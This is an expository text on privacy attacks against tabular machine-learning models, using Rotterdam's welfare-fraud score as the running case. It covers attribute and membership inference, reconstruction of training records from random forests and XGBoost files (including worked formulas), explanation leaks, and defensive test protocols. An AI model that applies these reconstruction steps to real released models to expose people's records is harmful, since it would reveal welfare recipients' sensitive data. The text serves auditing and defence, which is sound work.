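Jayaraman and Evans (2022) ran this comparison on two public datasets in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset. Census19 has about 1.7 million people from a 2019 US census survey, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000. Texas-100X has 925,128 hospital records, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.

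Always guessing "not Hispanic" gave the right ethnicity for 72 percent of patients, and imputation did equally well. Three black-box attacks, including the confidence-score attack by Mehnaz and colleagues, were right for only 58 to 64 percent. A fourth, which combined the model's confidence with imputation, was right for 74 percent. In the census data, the confidence-score attack got race right 6 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for always guessing the most common race. This is probably because the attack doesn't account for how common each value is.

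Jayaraman and Evans do not discuss one exception, gender in the census data, where the confidence-score attack was right 63 percent of the time and imputation only 59 percent. The attack uses the person's real income class, but the paper's version of imputation does not, so the extra 4 points may come from knowing the income class rather than from the model. A fair baseline has to use everything the attacker knows, including the outcome.

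They then set a more realistic task, in which the attacker picked the 100 people out of 10,000 who seemed most likely to have a sensitive value. The sensitive value was "Hispanic" in the hospital data (28 percent of records) and "Asian" in the census data (6 percent). The attacker had 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records of other people to learn from. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

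| Attack | Hospital: 5,000 | Hospital: 500 | Hospital: 50 | Census: 5,000 | Census: 500 | Census: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Black-box | 28% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Black-box with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| White-box | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| White-box with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

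The black-box attack did no better than picking people at random. Adding it to imputation helped a little when the attacker had few records, but most of the gains were within the margin of error.

The white-box attack was new. The attacker takes people whose ethnicity she knows, enters "Hispanic" for all of them and runs the model. She then looks for neurons (the units that make up a neural network) that respond more strongly to the people who really are Hispanic, and uses the ten best to rank everybody else. The attack gave her no clear advantage over imputation when she had 5,000 known records, but it gave her a large one when she had only 500 or 50, because the model had learned relationships that her small sample could not show.

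Part of that advantage comes from a poor baseline. With 50 hospital records, imputation was right for 24 percent of its picks, compared with 28 percent for random picking. On the census data, it did better with 50 records than with 500. A simpler method might have worked better with so little data and narrowed the gap. Still, the white-box attack beat random picking by about 20 points on the hospital data, so a better baseline would probably not have closed the gap.

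Even with 5,000 known records, the white-box attack singled out some people whom imputation missed. On average, imputation rated 75.8 hospital patients as unlikely to be Hispanic while the attack rated them as very likely. Of these, 38.6 were Hispanic, or 51 percent, compared with a base rate of 28 percent. An attacker who acted on these ratings would still be wrong about half the time. In the census data, the same comparison for Asian people singled out an average of 3.8 people, of whom 3.0 were Asian.

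Jayaraman and Evans removed the exposed patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 others became exposed. The researchers conclude that the model reveals relationships in the population rather than individual records. This fits the results for the 23, since their records were no longer in the training data. The other 16 are harder to interpret, because retraining changes a neural network somewhat even when the data stays the same.

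The white-box attack needs neurons, so it doesn't directly apply to a model made of decision trees, like Rotterdam's. The closest equivalent is the counts stored in tree files, which the 2015 attack used. A tester who has the model file should include these counts in the test.

### How good the attacker's statistics are

Kabir and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison is too generous to imputation, because few outsiders have a sample that closely matches an agency's private data. They distinguish ideal imputation, which learns from matching data, from practical imputation, which learns from data that differs in some way. These are their results for marital status in the Adult dataset:

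| People attacked | Confidence-score attack | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 74% | 65% |
| Most exposed 10%, by occupation | 82% | 82% | 65% |
| Most exposed 10%, by four attributes | 87% | 78% | 69% |

On average, the model helps an attacker less than a good set of statistics does, but it helps more in the most exposed group. Two things weaken the comparison. Each attacker chose its own 10 percent, so a row may compare different people. Marriage may also be much more common in a group defined by occupation, type of employer, race and sex than in the whole dataset. Always guessing "married" would then do well too, so each group needs its own baseline.

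The accuracy of the attacker's statistics would depend on the attribute. In one test, Kabir and colleagues gave the attacker a sample in which a category had a share of 10 or 20 percent instead of its true 52 percent, and imputation then did worse than the attacks. Nobody would get the marriage rate that wrong, since it is easy to look up, but an outsider could easily make an error that large about addiction among one city's welfare recipients.

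A dispute over the 2010 US census shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It concerned published population tables, not a risk score, but it is one of the few such disputes about a real government release. As Francis and Wagner recount it, John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported in 2021 that an attacker could use the tables to infer people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and census block. In 2022, Francis showed that simply guessing the majority group in each block worked even better, which eliminated the original claim. Abowd and colleagues then excluded everyone who belonged to their block's majority and still found a group at risk. In 2023 they reported 95 percent precision for 0.3 percent of the population, which would be roughly 900,000 people.

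### What an average hides

If an attack guesses correctly for 60 percent of 950 recipients and 95 percent of the other 50, its average accuracy is just under 62 percent, so those 50 people hardly affect the average.

To find such groups, Kabir and colleagues rank groups by the gap in the model's confidence described earlier. In a test on 51 groups from the census data, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.9 with the attacks' actual success. A rival method that used a separate labelled sample had a correlation of about −0.1, but it was unlikely to do well because its sample came from the unaltered data, not from the groups whose correlations Kabir and colleagues had set.

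Sometimes the exposed people share no obvious trait, and only the attacker's confidence in each guess distinguishes them. Francis and Wagner therefore measure precision together with coverage, the share of people about whom the attacker makes a guess. They call this "recall", but it differs from recall in the earlier results table. They ran 8,883 attacks on public datasets in which they had shuffled 20 percent of the values to protect people. Over 25 percent of these attacks posed a risk by their measure but counted as safe under an earlier method, which ignored coverage and used a weaker baseline.

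Their measure can also understate the risk to small groups, because it combines precision and coverage in one number. They count an attack with 92 percent precision on one person in 1,000 as safe, since few attackers would bother. In a city with 30,000 welfare recipients, that is 30 people, and an employee with a copy of the file could find them in an afternoon. For government scores, it is better to report precision and coverage separately.

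### Is a correct guess the model's fault?

One side in this dispute faults the model only for leakage beyond imputation. On this view, if addiction and benefit fraud are correlated, that is a fact about the population, and learning it is ordinary science. Francis and Wagner apply this view strictly, using as the baseline how well someone can predict the attribute for people whose records are not in the data. Against that baseline, the warfarin attack's advantage falls from 22 points to 3, and they conclude that Fredrikson and colleagues were wrong to call the model a privacy risk.

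Domingo-Ferrer argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) that an attacker who tests whether records were in the training data can be certain of a person's attribute only if the data cover the whole population and everyone who matches what the attacker knows has the same value for that attribute. Otherwise, the person can plausibly deny the inferred value. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), which he co-wrote, also treats full coverage as a necessary condition.

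Jayaraman and Evans argue that a correct inference harms the person whatever its source, but they see no added risk in releasing a model if anyone could draw the same conclusion from public data. They also cite Graham Cormode's 2011 argument that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it makes guesses about individuals more accurate, even if those people were not in the training data.

Suppose a welfare recipient has an addiction record, and her file was never in the training data. Her neighbour can already estimate from public health statistics that there is a 29 percent chance she has such a record, and the agency's flag doesn't change his estimate. His gossip may hurt her, but changing or withdrawing the model wouldn't help, because he would still have the statistics.

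Now suppose the link between addiction and flags appears only in the agency's files. Seeing her flag raises the neighbour's estimate from 10 to 29 percent. Under the strict version, she has lost no privacy, since her record wasn't in the training data, but the agency has still left her worse off. The strict version measures whether people would be safer keeping their data out of a dataset, a choice welfare recipients don't have. Neither side says much about the other 72 people the agency flagged, who have no addiction record but may face the same gossip.

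The contractor's analyst, who has the exact score and every other input, is a different case because what she learns comes from the recipient's own file, which the model used to calculate the score. *Robust Privacy* (2026) makes the same distinction between leaks from training data and leaks of the inputs behind a prediction. The analyst's attack works equally well on people inside and outside the training data, so a test that looks only for a difference between them would find no leak. Deniability doesn't help the recipient either, since the inference doesn't depend on who was in the training data.

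Jayaraman and Evans found that black-box attacks reveal little more than imputation does, but their attackers never saw the model's output for a person's true record, so the finding doesn't cover this case. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), inference from predictions is easiest when the predictions are individual, stable, precise and stored with an identifier. A risk score in a case file may well meet all four conditions.

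The most useful baseline for an agency is therefore what a particular attacker could work out without the model or its outputs. Comparing people in the training data with people outside it is still useful for finding the cause of a leak.

### A test protocol

Before starting, the tester writes down which fields the attacker knows, whether the attacker knows the real outcome, which outputs the attacker can see, and how precise those outputs are. The tester repeats the following steps for each kind of attacker and each sensitive attribute.

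1. **Measure the baseline without the model.** Train the best available predictor of the hidden attribute, using every field the attacker knows. Build one version from the agency's own records and another from data an outsider could realistically get. Leave out the people being tested, along with closely linked records such as a partner on the same claim, because these would make the baseline look better than it is.

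2. **Run the attack on the same people.** Combine the model's output with the baseline prediction, since an attacker would use both. If she would have white-box access, include attacks that read the model file. The leak is the improvement over the baseline.

3. **Check precision among the most confident guesses.** Rank the guesses by confidence and compare the top 10, 50 and 100 with the baseline's top 10, 50 and 100. Report how many people each figure covers and how uncertain it is: 45 correct guesses out of 50 are compatible with a true precision of anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. Francis and Wagner also divide the improvement by the room the baseline left for it:

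   relative gain = (attack precision − baseline precision) / (1 − baseline precision)

A rise from 10 to 30 percent gives 0.22, and a rise from 75 to 95 percent gives 0.80. The second rise is worse for the people concerned because it leaves the attacker with little doubt.

4. **Break down the results by group.** Give each group its own baseline. Among dozens of small groups, a few will look exposed by chance, so use half the records to find the exposed groups and the other half to confirm them.

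5. **Compare people inside and outside the training data.** Before training, set aside some records at random from the same pool. In Rotterdam, that pool would be people the city had investigated, because comparing them with all other recipients would mix up the effect of training with the effect of being selected. If the attack gains more on people inside the training data, the model has memorised some of their records, and the agency should change how it trains the model. If it gains equally on both, retraining without particular people won't help, and the agency has to limit who sees the outputs or stop using the attribute and the fields that stand in for it.

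## Recovering training records from a released model

Rotterdam refused to give journalists its training data, citing privacy, and then sent it to them by accident. The city had meant to share only histograms showing how often each value of each input occurred. But the HTML file it sent used the real individual records to draw the charts, when totals for each bar would have been enough. Lighthouse Reports found the records in the file's source code.

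The file contained the entire training dataset, according to the reporting team's account, Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that city officials did not know the data was there. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. They also lacked the fraud labels, so the journalists could not see what each investigation had found.

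Rotterdam described the data as partially anonymised, but removing names does little to hide the identity of people whose records are this detailed. The model's inputs include age, district, number of children, language and the number of days a person has lived at their address. A neighbour who knows these things about someone could probably find their row and learn about their debts, appointments and caseworkers' remarks. The neighbour would also learn that the city had investigated them, because the training data covers only people it investigated.

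The journalists moved the file to a secure location, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. They decided to keep the data for their analysis and delete it after publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law. The city said "this should not have happened", reported the leak to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data.

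The journalists illustrated their findings with a sample of 1,000 people from the training data. To avoid a leak of their own, they raised or lowered each person's score by a tiny amount. Otherwise, anyone who had the model file and knew a person's inputs could have calculated the exact score and looked for it in the sample.

The model file released in Rotterdam contained the training records, so no attack was needed to recover them. Testing is harder when a model file contains no records but still has enough information for someone to work them out.

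### Working backwards from a forest

Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) showed in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* that an attacker can recover training records from a random forest. Their attack uses the questions in each tree and the number of training cases of each class that reached each point in the tree. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, saves both with every forest by default.

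They illustrate the idea with four records and two trees. The records have no real-world meaning, so call the four yes-or-no attributes A to D and the two classes "fraud" and "no fraud". The first tree never uses A and the second never uses C. One pair of trees that fits their records looks like this:

| Tree | Answers on the path to the leaf | Fraud cases | No-fraud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C yes | 1 | 0 |
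| First | C no, B yes | 1 | 0 |
| First | C no, B no | 0 | 2 |
| Second | B yes | 1 | 0 |
| Second | B no, A no | 0 | 1 |
| Second | B no, A yes, D no | 0 | 1 |
| Second | B no, A yes, D yes | 1 | 0 |

The first tree shows that the two people who did not commit fraud both have "no" for B and C. The second tree shows that one of them has "no" for A, while the other has "yes" for A and "no" for D.

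The fraud cases require both trees at once. In the first tree, one of them has "yes" for B and "no" for C. The other has "yes" for C, and the tree never asks about that person's B. But the second tree has only one person with "yes" for B, so the person with "yes" for C must have "no" for B. Only one fraud leaf in the second tree fits, and everyone in it has "yes" for both A and D. The reconstructed table looks like this:

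| Record | A | B | C | D | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | ? | no fraud |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | no fraud |
| 3 | ? | yes | no | ? | fraud |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | fraud |

Two small trees determine 13 of the 16 values, and all 13 match the original records. A third tree that split A and D in other places could determine the other three.

With 100 records and 100 trees, nobody could do this by hand. Each tree shows how many people followed a path, but not which of them also followed a given path in another tree. Ferry and colleagues leave this to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of rules. The unknowns are each record's attributes, its class and the leaf it reaches in each tree. The main rules are:

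- Each record belongs to one class.
- Each leaf contains exactly the number of cases of each class that the file gives for it.
- A record can be in a leaf only if its attributes match every answer on the path to that leaf.

The solver fills in a value, works out what follows and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. Ferry and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. That offers little protection in practice, because a large forest repeats so much information about the same people that the solver can rule out most possibilities early.

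### The COMPAS tests

Ferry and colleagues tested the attack on the public COMPAS records, which they simplified to 15 yes-or-no attributes. They drew 100 records at random, trained forests of between 1 and 100 trees on them, and repeated this with five different samples. To measure the error, they paired each reconstructed record with a real one and counted the attributes that differed.

The reconstruction had no errors when the model had enough trees and no limit on their depth. With 100 trees, it took an average of 101 seconds. The attack also made no errors on samples of 100 records from the Adult census data and from a set of credit-card customers.

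These forests used all 100 records in every tree. Most forests use bootstrap sampling (bagging), which draws each tree's records from the full set and can draw the same record more than once. With 100 records, each tree leaves out about 37 and uses some of the others two or three times. A count of three in a leaf could then mean three people or one person counted three times. Many tables fit such a forest, so the solver looks for the most probable one.

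With bootstrap sampling, some error remained however many trees the forest had, but the attack still recovered around 90 to 95 percent of the individual values. If the errors were spread at random over the 15 attributes, only between 21 and 46 percent of the complete records would be entirely correct. On the credit-card data, the solver found no solution within five hours for four of the five largest forests.

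Ferry and colleagues then gave the solver the best available estimate of how often each record appeared in each leaf, and the error fell close to zero. The protection therefore depends on the attacker not knowing which records each tree used. An agency that publishes the random seeds from training may reveal this information, since an attacker can use the seeds to repeat the random draws.

Knowing some attributes of every person helped an attacker recover the remaining attributes with less error, but knowing some people's complete records hardly helped in recovering other people's. A contractor's analyst who has every column except addiction is therefore better placed to recover the missing data than someone who has complete files on half the claimants.

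A model that predicts poorly can still leak its training data. Ferry and colleagues found no link between a forest's accuracy on new cases and the attack's success, because the attack depends only on the counts and questions in the forest's trees.

### From 100 records to a city's files

A sample of 100 is much smaller than Rotterdam's training set of roughly 12,700. In larger tests by Ferry and colleagues, without bootstrap sampling, the attack still made no errors on 1,500 COMPAS records, although it took about two hours. It handled 750 records from the Adult data in just under four hours and 500 credit-card customers in under two hours. The tests on these two datasets went no further because the solver's software could not accept larger problems.

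Recovery time grew faster than the number of records, but slowly enough that large datasets remain within reach. Recovering 12,700 records would take around three days if the COMPAS trend continued, or more than five months if the credit-card trend did. These rough extrapolations assume records with 15 to 22 yes-or-no attributes, while Rotterdam's had 315 inputs, many of them numbers.

For a numeric field, the attack can recover only a range between two cut-offs. If the trees have cut-offs at 400 and 430 days for time at an address, the attacker might learn that someone had lived at theirs for between 400 and 430 days. More trees usually mean more cut-offs and narrower ranges.

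Recovering records with "zero error" is also less serious than it sounds because the attributes are simplified. The 15 COMPAS attributes come from only seven original ones, so many people will share the same combination. An attacker who recovers a record perfectly may not be able to tell whose it is. More detailed records would be harder to recover but much easier to link to a person.

Ferry and colleagues also compare the attack only with guessing each attribute at random, which is much weaker than the imputation baseline and so makes the attack look better. The choice of baseline hardly matters when the error is zero, but it does matter for the 90 to 95 percent figure.

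The attack needs white-box access, including the counts, and Ferry and colleagues left attacks on forests without counts to future work. A later attack, in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025), targets forests trained with deliberately added noise. Vidal and Ferry, who both worked on the original attack, add in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) that the danger grows when an organisation releases several models trained on the same data. An agency that rebuilds its model every year and publishes each version would come close to doing this.

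### Boosted trees

Rotterdam used gradient boosting, so the random-forest attack doesn't apply directly to its model. The leaves of a boosted model contain corrections to a running total, not counts of fraud cases. But some boosting software also saves figures from which an attacker can calculate the counts.

*TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover training records from models built with XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, or with a similar program. It studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. The attacker is one of the participants and tries to recover the others' data from the model's decision trees.

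The first tree gives away the most. Before it exists, the model assigns everyone the same starting prediction, b. Each person in a leaf then adds the same amount, b × (1 − b), to a total that the software saves for that leaf. If H is the total, the attacker can calculate:

number of people in the leaf = H / (b × (1 − b))

The value on the leaf reveals how many of them had the outcome that the model predicts. The attacker first recovers a second total, G, which adds up the gaps between prediction and outcome, and then uses it to count the positive cases:

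G = −(leaf value / learning rate) × (H + λ)

number of positive cases = number of people × b − G

The learning rate and λ are training settings that keep each tree's corrections small. Suppose b is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.3, λ is 1, and a leaf has a total of 3 and a value of 0.15. The leaf then contains 3 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 12 people. G is −(0.15 / 0.3) × (3 + 1) = −2, so 12 × 0.5 + 2 = 8 of them are positive cases. The attacker now has the same kind of count that scikit-learn saves for a forest. She then uses a solver to assign each person to a leaf in every later tree so that the totals match as closely as possible.

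Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the attack on two medical datasets, using models of 100 trees. The attack recovered between 73 and 87 percent of the values in a stroke dataset with 5,110 people and 11 attributes, depending on the training system. It recovered between 54 and 73 percent in a smaller diabetes dataset with only numerical attributes. It did better on the attributes most important to the model's predictions, recovering almost 96 percent of the values for the top five in the stroke data.

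That highest figure is also the most relevant to a released model, because it comes from a system where each participant trains a complete model alone before sharing it with the others, much as an agency does when it publishes its own model.

These percentages need more caution than those for random forests. A number counted as recovered if it was close enough to the true value, which for age in the diabetes data meant within 3.8 years. Fewer than 5 percent of the people in the stroke data had had a stroke, so the researchers added artificial cases to balance the two groups, and some recovered records may be artificial. A fair test would also include an imputation baseline, which measures how accurately the values can be guessed without the model.

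Boosting therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but nobody has shown that the attack would work on a file like Rotterdam's. Its success would depend on whether the city's software saved similar totals and how well a solver could handle 315 inputs and 500 trees.

### Finding out who was investigated

An attacker who can't recover whole records may still be able to tell whether a person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. In Rotterdam, this would show that the city had investigated that person. Domingo-Ferrer's deniability argument doesn't help here, because membership is itself the sensitive fact.

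Early attacks checked how confident the model was about a person, on the theory that models are more confident about records in their training data. This works badly because a model can also be confident about a new record that resembles hundreds in the training data. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) accounts for the difficulty of each record. The attacker trains many "shadow models", some with the person's record and some without it, and checks which group the real model resembles.

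In a fictional example, an attacker wants to know whether a model was trained on the record of a claimant with unusual circumstances. Shadow models trained without her record give her a score of about 0.55, and those trained with it, labelled as fraud, give her about 0.70. The real model gives her 0.71, so her record was probably in the training data. If she resembled hundreds of other claimants, both groups of shadow models might give her 0.55, and the attacker would learn nothing.

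The attack normally requires the person's true label, but in Rotterdam, someone who knows how an investigation ended already knows that it took place. An attacker without the label would have to train shadow models with each possible label and see whether the real score was higher or lower than expected. If that worked, it would reveal both the investigation and its outcome. The attacker would also need the claimant's full set of inputs and enough similar records to train the shadow models, which makes an insider a much more plausible attacker than a neighbour.

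Average accuracy is a poor measure of this attack for the same reason as with attribute inference. Researchers now usually report the true-positive rate, the share of real members that the attack finds, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly accuses. Suppose 3,000 of a city's 30,000 claimants are in the training data, and compare two attacks:

| | Members found | Non-members accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
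|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1: finds 60% of members, accuses 40% of non-members | 1,800 | 10,800 | 14% |
| Attack 2: finds 2% of members, accuses 0.1% of non-members | 60 | 27 | 69% |

The second attack finds only 60 people, far fewer than the first, but it puts those 60 at real risk, whereas an accusation from the first is weak evidence of membership. The last column also depends on how common members are, so a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that most accusations are correct. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be added to existing attacks to limit the expected share of accusations that are wrong.

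Rates this low can also be due to luck. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent allows one non-member to be wrongly labelled a member. An attack that labels six people as members and is right about five meets that rate, but picking six people at random would do at least as well about one time in nine. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) therefore recommends calculating how likely the result would be by chance.

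Preen and Smith wrote for the staff of trusted research environments, secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff check every result before it leaves. They ran LiRA with 100 shadow models on a range of tree-based models. Training settings that were risky on one dataset also tended to be risky on others, so an agency can rule out the riskiest ones before training. More accurate models were not more exposed, so safer settings don't necessarily make a model less accurate.

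Other recent work on tabular data (data in rows and columns) concerns synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones. Rotterdam agreed at one point in the negotiations to create such a dataset for the journalists, and Lighthouse Reports later made its own and called it fully anonymised. *MIA-EPT* (2025) gives a reason to check such claims. Its attack trains models on the synthetic records to predict each attribute from the others, then measures how well they predict a real person's attributes. It identified people whose records were used to train the generating model, at low false-positive rates and without access to that model.

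That attack targeted diffusion models, a complex type of generator, while Lighthouse Reports used a much simpler statistical method, so the result may not apply there. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) compared many attacks on synthetic data and found that none was best across all generators and datasets. Combining several attacks was more reliable, and a tester who tries only one could easily miss a leak.

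### Checks before releasing a model file

The checks below are for an agency that has decided in principle to release a model. Those that take the least effort come first. Failing a check is a good reason to stop the release, but passing doesn't prove that the model file is safe. Preen and Smith found that their structural warning signs were usually right when they appeared but missed some vulnerable models.

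1. Open every file in the release as plain text, including charts, reports and notebooks, and search for values from real records. Replace interactive charts with images or with tables of totals, and merge bars that cover only a few people. This check would have caught Rotterdam's mistake.

2. List everything stored in the model file. Some software keeps a copy of the training data in the saved model. Remove any records, row numbers, case counts, training totals and random seeds that the model doesn't need to calculate a score, then confirm that the scores haven't changed. The remaining questions and leaf values can still reveal something, so the later checks are still necessary.

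3. Count the training cases in each leaf. Statistical offices set a minimum group size for published tables, and Preen and Smith apply the same idea to trees. A rule against splitting small groups, like the one in the Italian tax forests, doesn't guarantee a large group in every leaf, so the tester should measure the smallest one.

4. Look for groups in which everyone has the same outcome. If every training case in a leaf is a fraud case, anyone who knows that a person was in the training data and fits the description knows the result of the investigation. Preen and Smith suggest a warning whenever the model gives any outcome a probability below k / N, where k is the minimum group size and N is the number of training cases. With a minimum of 10 and 12,700 cases, that is about 0.08 percent.

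5. Compare the size of the model with the size of the training data. For regression models, research environments typically require at least 10 more records than adjustable numbers. Rotterdam's model had at most 4,500 cut-offs and 5,000 leaf values for roughly 12,700 people, so it would pass. The forests in the COMPAS tests would fail, since 100 trees with even one question each have as many cut-offs as there were records.

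6. Try to reconstruct the training data from the exact file that will go out. If the full model is too large for the solver, train a smaller one with the same software and settings on a sample of the records. Report how many whole records the attack recovers as well as how many values, and compare both with the imputation baseline.

7. Run several membership attacks, using real records from inside and outside the training data. Report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, the number of people behind each figure and the probability of getting the same result by chance. Break the results down by group, because a model may memorise people who are rare in its training data. In Rotterdam, the 52 people under 27 would be an obvious group to check.

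8. Collect everything the agency has already released about the same people, including earlier versions of the model, synthetic data and fairness statistics. Repeat the reconstruction and membership tests with all of it available to the attacker, and do so again before each new version goes out.

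## What explanations of a score give away

An agency that keeps its model file secret may still have to explain a score to the person it investigates or to an auditor, in some places by law. The explanation might list how much each input added to the score, show the most similar past cases, or describe what differences would have kept the agency from flagging the person. Each of these reveals more than the score alone, and some reveal facts about other people.

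### Dividing a score among the inputs

Many explanation tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that produced it. The calculation starts with a reference case, changes its inputs one at a time to the person's real values, and records how much the score moves each time. The movement can depend on the order of the changes, so an input's Shapley value is the average movement it causes across all possible orders.

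Take the fictional claimant from the earlier examples and hold everything about her fixed except two inputs. The model gives 0.42 if she has neither an addiction record nor registered debts, 0.61 if she has only one of the two, and 0.75 if she has both. Suppose she has both, and the reference case has neither. The addiction record adds 0.19 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes second:

addiction contribution = ½ × (0.61 − 0.42) + ½ × (0.75 − 0.61) = 0.165

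Debts contribute the same amount, and the two contributions add up to 0.33, the difference between her score and the reference. Rotterdam's model has 315 inputs, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so software for real models uses shortcuts.

Suppose the claimant scores 0.61 and the contractor's analyst doesn't know whether she has debts. From the score alone, the analyst could put the probability of an addiction record at only about 31 percent, because debts would produce the same score. An explanation that shows 0.19 for addiction and zero for debts would confirm that she has an addiction record. Software often uses an average of many cases as the reference. People without an addiction record would then usually get a small negative contribution, so the sign alone would reveal whether she has one.

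Deleting the addiction field doesn't fully solve the problem, because other inputs can be correlated with it. If people with an addiction record miss more appointments, missed appointments will tend to contribute more to their scores.

### The first attribute-inference tests

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, ran the first tests of attribute inference from explanations. They used the Adult census data, the COMPAS records, a survey of US law students and data on credit-card customers. They trained a neural network of the same design on each dataset and explained its predictions with four methods.

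Duddu and Boutet consider an attacker who has records of people whose race and sex she knows. She collects the model's explanation for each record, trains a second model to predict race or sex from the explanations, and applies it to the explanations for other people's records. They tested this attack under two threat models. In one, race and sex are inputs, and the attacker sees other people's explanations but can't choose which records go into the model. In the other, the model's builder has removed both attributes, and the attacker submits the records herself.

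The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The ranges cover the four explanation methods. The figures for predictions come from an earlier study with the same setup.

| Data and hidden attribute | Attribute is an input: explanations | Attribute is an input: predictions | Attribute removed: explanations | Attribute removed: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
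| Adult, race | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 |
| Adult, sex | 0.91–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.95–1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.95–0.99 | 0.89 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Law students, race | 0.93–0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 |
| Law students, sex | 0.56–0.99 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.70 | 0.72 |
| Credit cards, sex | 0.73–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.75 |

The table leaves out race for the credit-card data because that dataset has no race field. When Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on that data in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they used age instead.

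Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations are a better target than predictions under both threat models. Their figures support this fairly well when the attribute is an input, most clearly for race in the COMPAS data. When the builder has removed the attribute, attacks on explanations and predictions do about equally well. Some of the scores also look better than they are. About 60 percent of the credit-card customers are women, so guessing that every customer is a woman gives an F1 score of 0.75, slightly higher than the attack's.

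The second threat model has a deeper problem because the attacker already has all the inputs. The software calculates the explanation from those inputs and the model, so the explanation can't contain anything about a person's race that the inputs don't. A fair baseline would predict race directly from the inputs. Duddu and Boutet reply that the inputs correlate too weakly with race and sex to explain their results. But they average the correlation over all inputs, which could hide one or two inputs that correlate strongly with either. They also report a correlation of 0.01 between sex and income in the Adult data, where Allana and colleagues found 0.22.

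With one explanation method, the attack that inferred law students' sex scored 0.56 when it used the whole explanation and 1.00 when it used only the contribution of sex. The whole explanation includes that contribution, so the low score must come from a badly trained attack model. A tester who gets a low score should try simpler attacks before calling an explanation safe.

All four explanation methods rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in an input. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradients. These results therefore don't carry over directly to a model like Rotterdam's.

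### Past cases and counterfactuals

A welfare office might justify a flag by showing the claimant similar cases in which investigators found fraud. In Rotterdam, that would have meant showing her the records of other people the city had investigated, along with the results.

*On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on seven explanation methods whose output includes at least one unprocessed value from the training data. All seven let an attacker infer whether a particular record was in the training data, and four also let the attacker extract training data. Several of the seven are charts that an auditor might request. One draws a separate line for each person in the training data, showing how that person's score would change with, for example, age. Another averages these lines but still plots points at values that occur in the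 training data. Spacing the points evenly would avoid revealing those values.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that gets the opposite decision. If x is the claimant's record, the software looks for a record c that solves:

minimise distance(x, c), subject to score(c) < cut-off

The software can either construct c or pick it from real records. A real record guarantees that the combination of values is possible, but using it discloses somebody's data. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, called this danger an explanation linkage attack. Suppose a letter tells a claimant that the city would not have flagged her if she had been 43, with three children, six years at her address, a record of addiction treatment and no debts. If she knows a 43-year-old neighbour with three children who moved in six years ago, she may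 have just learned about his treatment. She needs no technical skill and may learn it by accident.

Goethals and colleagues propose making each explanation "k-anonymous" by replacing exact values with ranges until it fits at least k people. The ranges may include people whom the model would still flag, so they also introduce a measure called pureness to check how valid the explanation remains. They found that generalising only the explanations gives better explanations than generalising the whole dataset. But if all k people have had addiction treatment, the claimant still learns that her neighbour has had it, so an agency should check the sensitive values as well as the size of the group.

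### One explanation, many explanations, and somebody else's

Much of this work is several years old. The most recent overview, *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), surveys 25 studies that used explanations to attack a model or its data. Thirteen copied the model, nine inferred whether a person's record was in the training data, and four recovered personal attributes or records; one study is counted twice. The survey finds that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. It mentions linkage from counterfactuals only as a related problem, so the evidence on that risk remains thin. It describes no attack on a live government score.

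Oksuz and colleagues argue that studies should compare an attacker who has the explanation with the same attacker without it. Many studies also improved the attack method, so their gains may not come from the explanation. In their survey, Oksuz and colleagues give Duddu and Boutet too much credit. They write that the pair tested four families of model, when the pair tested one design with four explanation methods, and they repeat the pair's claim that explanations do better than predictions.

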